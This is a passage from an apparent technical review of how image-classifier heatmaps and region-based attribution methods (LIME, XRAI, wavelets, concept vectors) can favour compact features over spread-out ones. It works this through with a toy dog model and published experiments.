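
| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 |
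| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The difference between tasks is much larger for Grad-CAM than for the plain gradient, and the scores for leaves all lie close together.

The SmoothGrad results fit the paper's hypothesis that plain gradient maps break up large areas. SmoothGrad evens out abrupt changes in the gradient by averaging over noisy copies of the image, and it was clearly more useful than the plain gradient on backgrounds but no better on leaves. The paper did not test the hypothesis directly, for example by measuring how broken up each map was.

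The experiment also doesn't quite compare spread-out features with compact ones, because the evidence may have covered a large area in both tasks. Leaf veins are fine, but they run across the whole leaf. The tasks differed in the width of the details. A plain gradient map may show a large network of thin lines but fail to show a large, even patch of snow. It might likewise show the individual hairs of a coat better than the coat's colour.

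What the network used is less certain here than in the planted-feature experiments. The researchers chose training pictures that would bias the classifier towards the background, but they describe its reliance on the background as apparent and did not test it by changing the background. The utility score also combines how accurate the map is with how easily people understand it.

### Does visibility explain the failures?

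Adebayo and colleagues explain the difference mainly by visibility, calling the tag and stripes visible and the blur non-visible. But in their experiments, the blur also differed from the tag in area. Zhou and colleagues separated visibility from area by keeping the altered region fixed and making the alteration stronger in five steps. For example, the width (standard deviation) of the blur ranged from 2 to 10 pixels, and the noise replaced 2% to 10% of the pixels in the stripe.

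The share of credit inside the region rose with each increase in visibility only for Gradient SHAP with the watermark, which suggests that visibility was not decisive. Even that rise may not be due to visibility alone, because Zhou and colleagues made the watermark more visible by enlarging its letters from 7 to 15 pixels, so the text covered more of the same rectangle.

So a spread-out feature doesn't reliably get easier to find as it gets stronger, at least within this range. The difference between the sky and the blur could instead depend on whether the evidence is something present or something missing. Zhou and colleagues found that heatmaps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that a network detects the watermark and defaults to the other class when there is none, which leaves no particular place for the map to highlight.

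Blur might work the same way. It removes fine detail, so a network could recognise a blurred background by the weak response of its detectors for edges and texture. But sky and bamboo have colours and patterns that can activate a detector. This would explain why maps showed one background better than the other, but no experiment has tested it.

### Does the lack of a location explain them?

The blur was confined to the background, so the maps can't have missed it for lack of a location. All three features planted in the 2022 study had a definite location, which allowed the researchers to draw an ideal map.

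The study also tested concept vectors, which don't divide credit among pixels. They revealed the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur, just as the heatmaps did. Sharing credit among many pixels therefore can't fully explain the failure on blur. Something about blur itself, or about the way these networks represent it, seems to make it hard to detect.

Features without a location influence networks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 features in a network: four visual styles that affect an entire picture, four small patches and four kinds of everyday object. Giving a picture the texture of elephant skin made the network predict "ice cream" every time. The other styles, such as wood grain, worked in 82% to 98% of cases, so the styles worked about as often as the patches, which succeeded in 92% to 98%.

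However, they tested heatmaps only on the patches. They measured the correlation between the heatmap and a mask that marks the feature's position. For a style, the mask would have the same value everywhere, so the correlation would be undefined. Zhou and colleagues' measure, the share of a heatmap's credit that falls inside the feature's region, would be 100% for any heatmap, because a style covers the whole picture. Tests of this kind can only show how well heatmaps find features that have a location, so they leave out the properties that heatmaps are probably least suited to show.

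Even compact features can evidently be hard for heatmaps to find. The patches were 64 pixels wide, covered about 8% of the picture, and had softened edges so that the network would not simply learn to look for sharp ones. Of 16 heatmap methods, only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector on both networks.

For properties of the whole picture, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* recommends supplementing heatmaps with measures such as overall contrast or brightness. Changing a property, as the 2026 experiment did with fur colour, doesn't require a mask either.

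### What a test of size would need

The planted-feature experiments all used convolutional networks, mostly ResNet and VGG models. Vision transformers, which are now common, divide a picture into patches and pass information between all of them. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, contain one. Heatmaps for either kind of model could spread or concentrate credit differently, but no replication on these models appears to isolate the effect of a feature's size.

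Such a test would put a compact feature and a spread-out one in the same picture and make the network rely on each by a known amount. It would then vary the area of one feature while keeping its contrast and its effect on the output constant. If the toy model's arithmetic carries over, the feature should become dimmer in the heatmap as it grows, while the sum of the heatmap values over its region stays the same.

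Keeping the removal effect constant would be difficult, because a feature's size can change how much a network uses it. *Corner Cases* (2025) placed objects of different sizes on misleading backgrounds and found that networks were more likely to ignore the background when the object was larger. In one example, a network classified the larger version of an object correctly but misclassified the smaller version as a goldfish. The paper illustrates these cases with Grad-CAM maps but doesn't measure how object size affects the maps. If a heatmap shifts from the background to the object as the object grows, the shift may therefore reflect a real change in what the network uses. Researchers would have to measure the removal effect again at every size.

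## Should a region's score be a sum, an average or a peak?

Given a heatmap and an outline of the fur, one can reduce the fur's thousands of attributions to a single number by adding them up, averaging them or taking the highest. In the toy model, this choice decides which feature comes first:

| | Sum | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Fur | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
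| Rest of the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum measures how much of the output the method credits to the whole region. The average measures how concentrated that credit is, and the peak is the credit of the strongest pixel. We need the sum to find out whether the toy model relies more on the fur or on the snout, since here the sum equals the removal effect. The average is a better guide to where a 400-pixel sticker would lower the output most, since covering the snout lowers it by 1 point and covering the same area of fur lowers it by only 0.12.

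The main argument for the sum is that completeness carries over from pixels to regions. Here the three sums add up to the score of 4. Averages and peaks don't add up to anything comparable. They also don't reflect how much of a feature there is. If the coat were twice as large and each pixel contributed as much as before, the fur would supply 6 points instead of 3, but its average and peak would still be 0.0003.

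*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), which applies attribution to brain data, considers the same options and uses a simple sum. It notes that the maximum might suit a task that only a few neurons handle, but is very sensitive to outliers in noisy recordings.

The average also depends on how tightly the outline fits. A 40 × 40 pixel box around the toy snout contains 1,200 empty pixels, which reduce the average to a quarter of its value but leave the sum at 1.

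Averaging can also penalise large regions when it combines heatmaps for different outputs. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) studies a network that classifies every voxel of a brain scan, so each voxel of a lesion has its own heatmap. Averaging these heatmaps gives large lesions systematically lower values, because voxels far apart hardly influence each other. The paper therefore takes the value with the largest magnitude across the heatmaps at each position and keeps its sign.

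The sum is only meaningful if the attributions obey completeness at least roughly, which plain gradients don't.

### Small errors over a large area

The main weakness of sums is that small errors accumulate. Suppose noise adds 0.0002 to the absolute value of every attribution in the toy heatmap. That is less than one fur pixel's credit, but across the 39,776 irrelevant background pixels it adds up to about 8, more than the total for the fur and snout combined.

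If the noise is as often negative as positive, most of it cancels. With independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.0002, the total for a region of n pixels has a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √n. For the background, this is only about 0.04. The cancellation fails if one removes the signs before adding:

| Sum of the attributions | Snout | Fur | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
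| Without noise | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.0002 added to every pixel | 1.08 | 5.00 | 7.96 |
| Signed noise, signs kept | 1 ± 0.004 | 3 ± 0.02 | 0 ± 0.04 |
| Signed noise, absolute values | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Signed noise, positive values only | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

(The last three rows use normally distributed noise.) Even when we count only positive values, the background narrowly beats the fur.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring pixels pass through the same detectors. If all the pixels in each 10 × 10 block had the same error, the background's signed total would vary by about 0.4 instead of 0.04. This variation is still well below the snout's total, but it could hide a weaker feature.

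*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) sums absolute values to measure what share of a map falls in the correct region, because the test is of location rather than direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does not use absolute values for its localisation scores. Absolute values are reasonable for measuring location, but if they were used to rank a dog's features, they would make the noise in a large region look like importance.

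A signed sum can hide strong influences that cancel out. If half the fur added 3 points and the other half subtracted 3, the fur's sum would be 0, which correctly predicts that removing all the fur changes nothing. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately shows both influences, although noise inflates both sums.

A few extreme pixels can also distort a sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) considered scoring heatmaps by the share of attribution inside a box around the object. Plain gradient maps scored best on this measure with ResNet-50, because a few extreme values dominated the sum. The paper instead counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lay in a box of n pixels, which gave those pixels equal weight.

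Noise also affects peaks. Under the signed noise in the table, the highest of the 39,776 background pixels would typically reach about 0.0008, nearly three times the credit of a noise-free fur pixel. A larger region is more likely to contain such a pixel.

### Correcting for noise and area

If every pixel carries the same added noise, we can measure it in a region that the model ignores and subtract it. In the toy example, a background patch as large as the fur totals 2, so the fur's corrected total is 5 − 2 = 3. A patch as large as the snout totals 0.08, so the snout's corrected total is 1.08 − 0.08 = 1. But in a real network, we don't know in advance which regions the model ignores.

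Comparing a region with randomly chosen pixels avoids this problem but reduces the fur's lead. With the same added noise, 10,000 random pixels of the toy image have an expected total of 2.80, and 400 have 0.11. The fur's excess is then 2.20, the snout's is 0.97 and the background's is −3.17. The fur comes first again, but its score is only 2.3 times the snout's instead of 3 times, because a large random sample contains many fur pixels.

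Besides the sum and the density, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* uses a measure called gain, which divides a brain area's relevance by the average for the same area in healthy controls. The controls' heatmaps also contain some relevance for Alzheimer's disease. The division largely cancels the effect of the area's size, but gain measures how much a patient differs from healthy people, not how much of the output comes from the area. A tiny area with almost no relevance in either group could have a high gain.

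In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues subtracted the average Grad-CAM value of each picture's background from that of its object. Among the pictures with the lowest differences, they found networks using water to recognise ships and twigs to recognise birds. A high difference would not rule out such shortcuts, because a background can have a lower average than the object but a larger total.

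Moayeri and colleagues faced the same question when they added noise to the pictures themselves. With equally strong noise on every pixel, a larger region receives more noise in total, so they repeated the test with noise normalised to avoid a bias against larger regions. They found similar results. The noise tests also showed large differences between networks in how much they relied on the object, but the overlap between the Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar across networks. A region's score can therefore miss such differences however it is calculated.

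A compromise between sum and average is possible. To match phrases to parts of a picture, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, scored each segment by

sum ÷ areaᵞ

With γ = 0 this is the sum, and with γ = 1 it is the average, which is close to *XRAI*'s gain per unit of area. They tried γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and chose the best value for each heatmap method, usually 0.5.

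At γ = 0.5 the toy snout scores higher than the fur (0.05 against 0.03), but at γ = 0.25 the fur scores higher (0.30 against 0.22). The order changes at about γ = 0.34. A value that works for finding the region a phrase describes may not work for measuring what a network relies on, so the tuning doesn't settle the question here.

If the errors are independent, dividing a region's sum by the square root of its area (an exponent of 0.5) measures how clearly the region stands out from noise, because the noise in the sum also grows with the square root of the area. In the toy example, the snout's total is 250 standard deviations above zero and the fur's is 150, so we can be more certain that the snout matters at all, even though the fur matters more.

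The simplest remedy is to report a region's area beside its sum. Readers can then calculate the average and see when a high total comes from a very large region with hardly any credit per pixel.

### Ranking the parts of a Chihuahua

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use averages to summarise hundreds of heatmaps. They call their summaries Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each picture, such as eyes or ears, and the table lists for every part

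sum of the attributions in the segment ÷ number of pixels in the segment

They take the absolute value only after averaging, so that random positive and negative errors can cancel. They then rank the segments within each picture and combine the tables for many pictures.

Hinns and Martens ran one test on 100 pictures of Chihuahuas with a VGG16 network. ChatGPT proposed twelve characteristic parts of the dog, and they edited the list. The eyes ranked first, and the most influential segments were all parts of the face. Hinns and Martens think this makes sense for a network that must distinguish Chihuahuas from thousands of other classes, and they may be right. But an average per pixel would also rank the eyes first if the coat had a larger total spread over many more pixels.

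Six heatmap methods largely agreed on the ranking. Their agreement doesn't test the effect of size, because every method's attributions were divided by area in the same way. Hinns and Martens also caution that the agreement can be misleading because their main diagrams rank a segment last in any picture where the program fails to find it, which favours parts that are easy to detect.

A segment's score also depends on where its border is drawn. Heatmaps often assign the most credit to edges, so Hinns and Martens widened each segment by two pixels on every side. This nearly doubles the area of an eye 10 pixels wide but adds only 8% to a body 100 pixels wide. The pixels just outside a part therefore affect its average much more when the part is small.

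In a second test, they added watermarks to pictures of zebras and trained networks to distinguish zebras from horses. In one summary, the watermark had an average attribution of 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. In a picture with exactly these averages, the mane would have a larger total than the watermark if it covered more than 2.6 times as many pixels, and the hooves would if they covered more than 10 times as many. The published rankings use the average, but the tables also record each segment's size and total attribution, so anyone with the data could rank the segments by total.

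In the watermark test, the ranking detected the shortcut early but was a poor measure of how much the network relied on it. Hinns and Martens varied the share of zebra training pictures that had a watermark and compared accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras had one, before it had much effect on accuracy. As the share rose beyond 25%, the accuracy gap grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the network used only the watermark. Over the same range, the watermark's mean rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5.

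The watermark's size and colour stayed the same, so neither can explain why its rank rose with training. Comparing the same segment across networks largely avoids the problem of area, which remains when comparing a watermark with a mane.

The formula comes from *Global Saliency*, in which Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) studied the ink that doctors use to mark skin lesions. They averaged the attributions over the inked pixels in each of 12,563 photographs. In the original training data, the share of pictures with ink ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for one precancerous condition, so a network could treat ink as a clue to the diagnosis. In a second training set, ink was equally common for all diagnoses.

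The average attribution on the ink was related to the network's errors. As Pfau and colleagues included pictures with more attribution on the ink, accuracy fell for most diagnoses but rose for melanoma and for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. This is consistent with the network wrongly treating ink as evidence for those two diagnoses.

Pfau and colleagues start from completeness but then divide the ink's total attribution by its area, so the result is no longer a share of the output. A long line can have the same average as a short one even if it adds far more to the output.

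They also tried a peak score, the share of a picture's top 2% of pixels that lie in the ink. With Grad-CAM, both the average and the peak score reflected the bias in the training data. With a variant of gradient times input, only the average did. But in a preliminary comparison, that variant's peak score predicted the network's errors best.

This peak score depends heavily on its cut-off. The top 2% of the toy image is about 1,004 pixels, of which 400 belong to the snout and 604 to the fur, so the fur scores higher. In the top 0.5%, all the pixels belong to the snout.

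### Scores for the heatmaps themselves

Researchers also use peaks, sums and averages to decide which heatmap method is best. If their test rewards concentrated maps, methods that favour compact features will tend to score higher.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, one of the most common tests. A program finds the highest value in the heatmap and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the right class. The score is the fraction of attempts that are hits. One bright pixel on a dog's nose is enough for a hit, even if the heatmap is black over the rest of the dog.

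Which version of a heatmap method does better can depend on whether the task is to point to an object or draw a box around all of it. One study tested two versions of a method that passes the output signal back only through connections with positive weights. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object. With the GoogleNet classifier, it scored 85.1% in the pointing game on one data set, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary version. When the task required a box around the whole object, the contrastive version failed 57.0% of the time and the ordinary one 38.7%.

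The pointing game has other weaknesses. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on the same data set. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) adds that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses the background.

*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the peak with the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the object's box. The two measures can favour different methods. In *READ* (2026), a study of heatmaps for a video model, MambaLRP's peak fell inside the boxes around hands and objects most often, but the paper's own method placed the largest share of its positive attribution there.

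*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines a score for each approach. Mass accuracy is the share of the total inside the correct region. Rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the region contains and counts how many lie inside it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses rank accuracy to compare heatmaps with regions marked by experts. The toy heatmap would get these marks:

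| Measure | If the snout is the correct region | If the fur is the correct region |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| Mass accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Rank accuracy barely distinguishes the two features. The fur scores 0.96 because the snout fills only 400 of the top 10,000 places, however bright it is.

Deletion and insertion tests don't need a correct region. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) describes a version of the deletion test that blacks out the 448 highest-scoring pixels at each step and records the probability of the class. A small area under the probability curve counts as good. The insertion test starts from a black picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area counts as good.

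For the toy model, we can use the class score instead of the probability and express the area as a fraction of its maximum:

| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Snout, then fur | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Fur, then snout | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Both tests give a better score to the map that ranks the snout first. For a linear model, the best order is from the highest attribution per pixel to the lowest, because the horizontal axis is the number of pixels. Optimised deletion masks have the same bias when their objective includes a penalty per pixel. A good score confirms that the brightest pixels have the largest effect for their area, but not that the brightest feature has the largest total effect.

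Counting deletions by region instead of by pixel reverses the result. If deleting the whole snout or the whole fur counts as one step, deleting the fur first lowers the score from 4 to 1, while deleting the snout first lowers it only to 3. *NObSP* (2026) deletes regions when it tests coarse heatmaps, because changes to single pixels are finer than the heatmaps' resolution.

*NObSP* also reports sparseness, a score that is higher when a heatmap concentrates its credit in few places. A correct map of a network that uses the whole coat would score low. The paper warns that no single measure is neutral between types of heatmap, and says it notes each measure's bias where relevant.

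### Weighting a score by size

A score based on the share of attribution inside a box favours large objects, because even a completely even heatmap scores higher when the box is larger. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, corrected for this with a size-weighted score:

weighted score = (attribution inside the box ÷ total attribution) × (area of the picture ÷ area of the box)

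They counted only positive attributions. An even heatmap always scores 1, whatever the size of the box.

The correction changed the ranking of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without it, an even heatmap already scored 0.547 on average, and the nine methods ranged from 0.632 to 0.714. Guided backpropagation fell from second to sixth after weighting, while the same variant of relevance propagation stayed first.

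The weighted score equals Clark and colleagues' relative importance, which is the region's average divided by the picture's average, so the toy snout again scores about 31 and the fur about 3.8. The weighting turns the sum into an average, which removes the advantage that large regions have in a sum. This is useful for testing whether a heatmap finds small objects, but using it to rank the parts of a dog would bring back the snout-fur problem.

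The weighted score also gives small objects more influence on the overall result. The highest possible score is 50 if the box covers 2% of the picture, but only 2 if it covers half. Kohlbrenner and colleagues intended this emphasis, because small objects are harder to locate. They also plotted the unweighted share against box size, with the even heatmap as a reference line, which shows how a method performs at each size.

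## Can attribution to regions, scales or concepts correct the bias?

In the toy example, the fur looks dim because the heatmap divides its 3 points among 10,000 pixels. If the whole patch were one unit, it would score 3 against the snout's 1. Researchers have tried using image regions, scales (fine detail or coarse shapes) and concepts such as "striped" as larger units. The results depend on how they define the units, and a poor definition can bring the bias back or reverse it.

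### Regions

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides a picture into segments, usually patches of similar colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe a typical run with about 100 segments. The program makes 1,000 altered copies of the picture, and in each copy every segment has a 50% chance of being replaced. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which segments are visible. A segment's coefficient in this formula is its score.

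Suppose the snout, the fur and the rest of the toy image are three segments, and LIME makes altered copies of the image by blacking out segments. The snout then scores 1, the fur 3 and the rest 0. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that for a linear model, with enough altered copies, a segment's score approaches the sum of each pixel's weight times its value. In their experiments on sufficiently smooth networks, the scores also resembled integrated gradients summed over each segment. So LIME gives roughly a total for each region, though it does this by hiding segments rather than adding up pixel scores.

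Shapley values can also be calculated for segments instead of pixels, and they give the same 1 and 3. When only two segments matter, an exact calculation takes four runs of the model: one with neither segment, one with each alone and one with both.

If we cut the fur into 25 squares of 20 × 20 pixels, each square scores 0.12, and the snout is again 8.3 times as prominent, although the model is the same. LIME usually highlights only the segments with the highest positive scores, often the top five, which here would be the snout and four fur squares. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that LIME has no rule for how many segments to select.

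Adding up the 25 scores may or may not restore the fur's total:

| How the fur counts | Score of the fur as one segment | Total of 25 segments, LIME | Total of 25 segments, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its visible area | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A tenth is enough | 3 | almost 0 | 3 |
| Only if complete | 3 | almost 0 | 3 |

The LIME column assumes many altered copies, all with equal weight in the fit. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the pattern in the last row. If a detector responds only when p segments are all visible, each segment gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ of the output. They confirmed this on a handwritten digit. If the detector needed 25 segments, each would get less than a ten-millionth of the output.

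Shapley totals look more robust in this table only because the snout and the fur don't interact. Suppose instead that the model outputs 4 when both are fully visible and 0 otherwise. With one segment for each, they get 2 apiece. If we cut the fur into 25 squares, each of the 26 segments gets about 0.15, and the fur's total rises to 3.85. Dividing a feature more finely can therefore increase its total credit while making each piece look less important.

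The scores also depend on what replaces a hidden segment. By default, LIME fills it with the segment's own average colour. Every segment of the toy image already has a single colour, so this changes nothing and all scores are 0. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important segment can score close to zero if the replacement resembles it. In a photo of a real dog, the average colour removes the texture of the fur but keeps most of its colour. If a network relied on coat colour, its output would hardly change, even if the whole coat were one segment.

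Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested the effect of the partition on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They used a text-recognition program to draw boxes around the text and divided the remaining area into a grid. The table shows how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the segments, and how well the ranking did in the insertion test:

| Partition | Agreement between runs | Insertion score |
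|---|---|---|
| Text boxes, rest as one segment | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Finer grids made the explanations less stable, probably in part because LIME had to estimate more scores. But the coarsest partition with text boxes did worst of these four on insertion, so larger segments are not always better.

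The partition also affected whether LIME revealed a shortcut, the network's use of identification codes printed on the documents. The text boxes exposed these codes, while the colour-based segments often obscured them. The codes are compact, so a poor partition can hide compact features as well as spread-out ones. Telnoff and colleagues did not test whether LIME ranks a compact and a spread-out feature correctly when the network's reliance on each is known.

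### Regions that grow by density

*XRAI* avoids committing to a single partition. It divides the picture six times, from fine to coarse, and widens every segment by 5 pixels so that it includes the edges. It computes integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, then builds up a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest

gain = attribution of the newly added pixels ÷ number of newly added pixels

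XRAI divides by area, so it ranks segments by density and picks the toy snout before the fur. The published results use a variant that averages over both old and new pixels, but it also picks the snout first. Widening the segments adds proportionally more empty pixels to the snout than to the fur, which reduces the ratio of the snout's gain to the fur's from 8.3 to 4.5.

In the paper's examples, XRAI also picked a leopard's face before its body, and a spaniel's ears, eyes and snout before the rest of the dog. As with the Chihuahua ranking, dividing by area could produce this order even if the body had the larger total attribution. A reader could correct for this by recording how much attribution each step adds.

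XRAI does reduce a different problem, the arbitrary division of credit between neighbouring pixels. The paper illustrates this problem with a two-pixel model that outputs 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and much less when either changes. Both pixels matter equally at that point, yet integrated gradients sometimes give one of them no credit, because the split depends on the model's behaviour far from the actual image. The credit for the two pixels always sums to 1. Regions can therefore be more reliable than pixels even when their ranking still favours small features.

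Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, criticise XRAI for segmenting images without regard to the model, which they argue makes maps of natural photographs look more coherent at the expense of faithfulness. XRAI located objects in photographs better than their own method (0.836 against 0.738, where 1 is perfect) but was slightly worse at locating signs of eye disease in retinal images (0.805 against 0.831). Neither comparison shows whether XRAI ranks compact and spread-out features correctly.

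### Groups that belong together

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for scoring groups. For every possible set of features, it compares the actual change in the output when the set is removed with the change that the features' scores predict. The sum of these differences is the total deletion error.

Suppose four patches of fur together contribute 3 points, but only if all four are visible. If each patch gets a score of 0.75, the scores add up to the correct loss of 3 points for removing all four. But they predict a loss of only 0.75 for removing one patch, when the actual loss is also 3. Giving each patch a score of 3 corrects the prediction for removing one, but then the predicted loss for removing all four is 12. No set of individual scores predicts the loss correctly in every case.

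You and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error for up to 20 features and found that it grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They conjecture that this trend continues, but they do not prove it. They do prove that using groups of features can reduce the error to zero when the output is a sum of products and each product has its own group.

The theorem concerns interactions between features, not their size. In the toy model, the ordinary pixel attributions already have zero deletion error, because removing any set of pixels lowers the model's score by exactly the sum of their attributions, yet the fur still looks dim. A group score can do worse, because the definition in You et al. treats a group as lost if any member is missing. Removing a single fur pixel would then count as a loss of 3 points instead of 0.0003.

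Their practical method builds a new model around an existing network. One trained component selects groups of patches, the original network makes a prediction from each group alone, and another component assigns weights to these predictions. The final prediction is their weighted sum. All groups have the same area, 20% of the picture. In the toy image, the fur would almost exactly fill one group, but the snout's group would need 9,635 pixels from outside the snout.

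On a set of ImageNet photographs, the new model had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original, though the 14 alternatives tested all had higher error rates than the new model. The weights describe how the new model combines its groups, so they don't directly show what the original network relied on.

You et al. also applied the method to cosmology, training a model to estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps of its matter. The maps contain both spread-out features (voids, which are large regions with little matter) and compact ones (clusters, which are small, dense spots). When the model estimated the average density of matter, voids had an average weight of 50.7% and clusters 34.0%.

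Here the spread-out feature ranked first, which agrees with an earlier study's finding that voids matter most in maps with little noise. The method can therefore give a large feature a high weight, but this result doesn't show that the weight is correct, because the true contributions are unknown and a group that contains a cluster also contains much else.

### Averaging over larger windows

Another approach keeps the pixel map but looks at it on several scales. The table shows the highest average in the toy heatmap when a square window slides across each feature:

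| Width of the window | Snout | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 20 pixels | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 58 pixels | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 100 pixels | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

At 100 pixels the order has reversed, and the ratio of 3 to 1 matches the features' totals. Wider windows give the same ratio as long as they don't cover both features. On a real dog, however, a window large enough for the coat would usually include the snout too. Choosing a width also requires knowing roughly how large the relevant features are.

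### Evidence at different blur widths

Xu and colleagues' method, Blur Integrated Gradients, separates scales while it computes the attributions. Instead of gradually brightening a black picture, it starts from a very blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. For each pixel, it calculates

sum over all steps of (gradient at the current blur × change in the pixel's value)

Since every step has a known blur width, we can see at which widths the evidence for a class accumulates. Using a network trained on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that most of the evidence for "Maltese dog" accumulated between blur widths of 3 and 0, and most of the evidence for "steel arch bridge" between 6 and 3. They suggest that the network needs fine detail to distinguish dog breeds but can recognise a bridge from its coarse structure.

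The dogs and bridges filled similar areas of their pictures, so object size does not explain the difference. The blur width measures how fine a pattern is, not how much of the picture it covers. Fur may cover most of a dog, but very little blur removes both its individual hairs and the fine details of the snout. The method could therefore assign fur and snout to the same scale.

Attribution to scales separates the snout from the fur better when each is an even patch. If the background of the toy image were black, a blur of about 7 pixels would remove half the snout's contribution, while removing half the fur's would take about 37 pixels. Contrast complicates the interpretation. Xu and colleagues note that features with less variation in brightness disappear at smaller blur widths.

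The finished map, which adds up all the steps, doesn't correct the size effect. The toy score is linear, so the route from the blurred picture to the sharp one doesn't affect the totals, and the snout is still 8.3 times as bright as the fur. In the original toy image, where every pixel has the value 1, blurring changes nothing away from the borders, so the method would give no credit to either feature, like LIME with average colours.

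Blur and a plain baseline also favour different properties. In a picture of a baboon, integrated gradients emphasised the pink face and bottom when the baseline was a greyscale copy, while the blur version emphasised the animal's overall shape. Xu and colleagues describe these as biases towards colour and shape. The blur version could therefore understate the importance of an evenly coloured coat to a network that relies on it.

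### Wavelets and frequencies

A wavelet is a small pattern with a particular position and size. Software can describe a picture as a sum of wavelets, each with a coefficient that sets its strength. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues calculate gradients or integrated gradients for these coefficients instead of for pixels in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024). Adding up the results for all wavelets of one size gives the importance of that scale.

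In one example, the evidence for "elephant" came from the trunk and ears at several scales, including fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) gives another example, an aerial photograph containing a solar panel and a swimming pool. The panel mattered at three scales, but the pool only at the 4–8 pixel scale. A pixel map would show both places but not this difference in scale.

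Larger units split a feature's credit into fewer shares, but a feature bigger than the unit is still split. In the simplest kind of wavelet description, some coefficients represent the average brightness of a block. Multiplying such a coefficient by its gradient gives the block's total attribution. With blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the toy snout scores 1 if it lies within one block, while each of the many blocks inside the fur scores 0.31. Ranking single coefficients can therefore still put the snout first.

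Kasmi and colleagues tested the wavelet totals for each scale on networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. Earlier research had found that such networks rely more on coarse structure than ordinary ones do. The totals for 1,000 pictures showed the same difference, which is evidence that the totals reflect how networks use scale.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the integrated-gradients version scored 0.45 for insertion, compared with 0.36 for Grad-CAM and 0.11 for integrated gradients on pixels. It also did best on deletion. However, these tests don't measure whether compact and spread-out features each receive the right total attribution.

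Fourier analysis describes a picture as a sum of waves that each extend across all of it. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) reports that vision transformers needed only 4% of these Fourier features to classify 80% of ImageNet samples correctly. Even a texture that covers every pixel may need only a few of these waves if it is regular.

Conversely, a small, sharp detail is spread over many Fourier features, because a single bright pixel contains every frequency in equal strength. We would therefore expect a ranking of single frequencies to favour regular textures over snouts, which could replace one bias with the opposite one. A Fourier feature also has no location, so its score can't separate the texture of the fur from a similar texture in the grass.

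### Concepts

Concept vectors don't require an outline or a choice of scale. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced them together with a test called TCAV. To measure the influence of fur, one would proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show fur and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one of its layers.
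3. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector for fur.
4. For many pictures of dogs, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the score for "dog".

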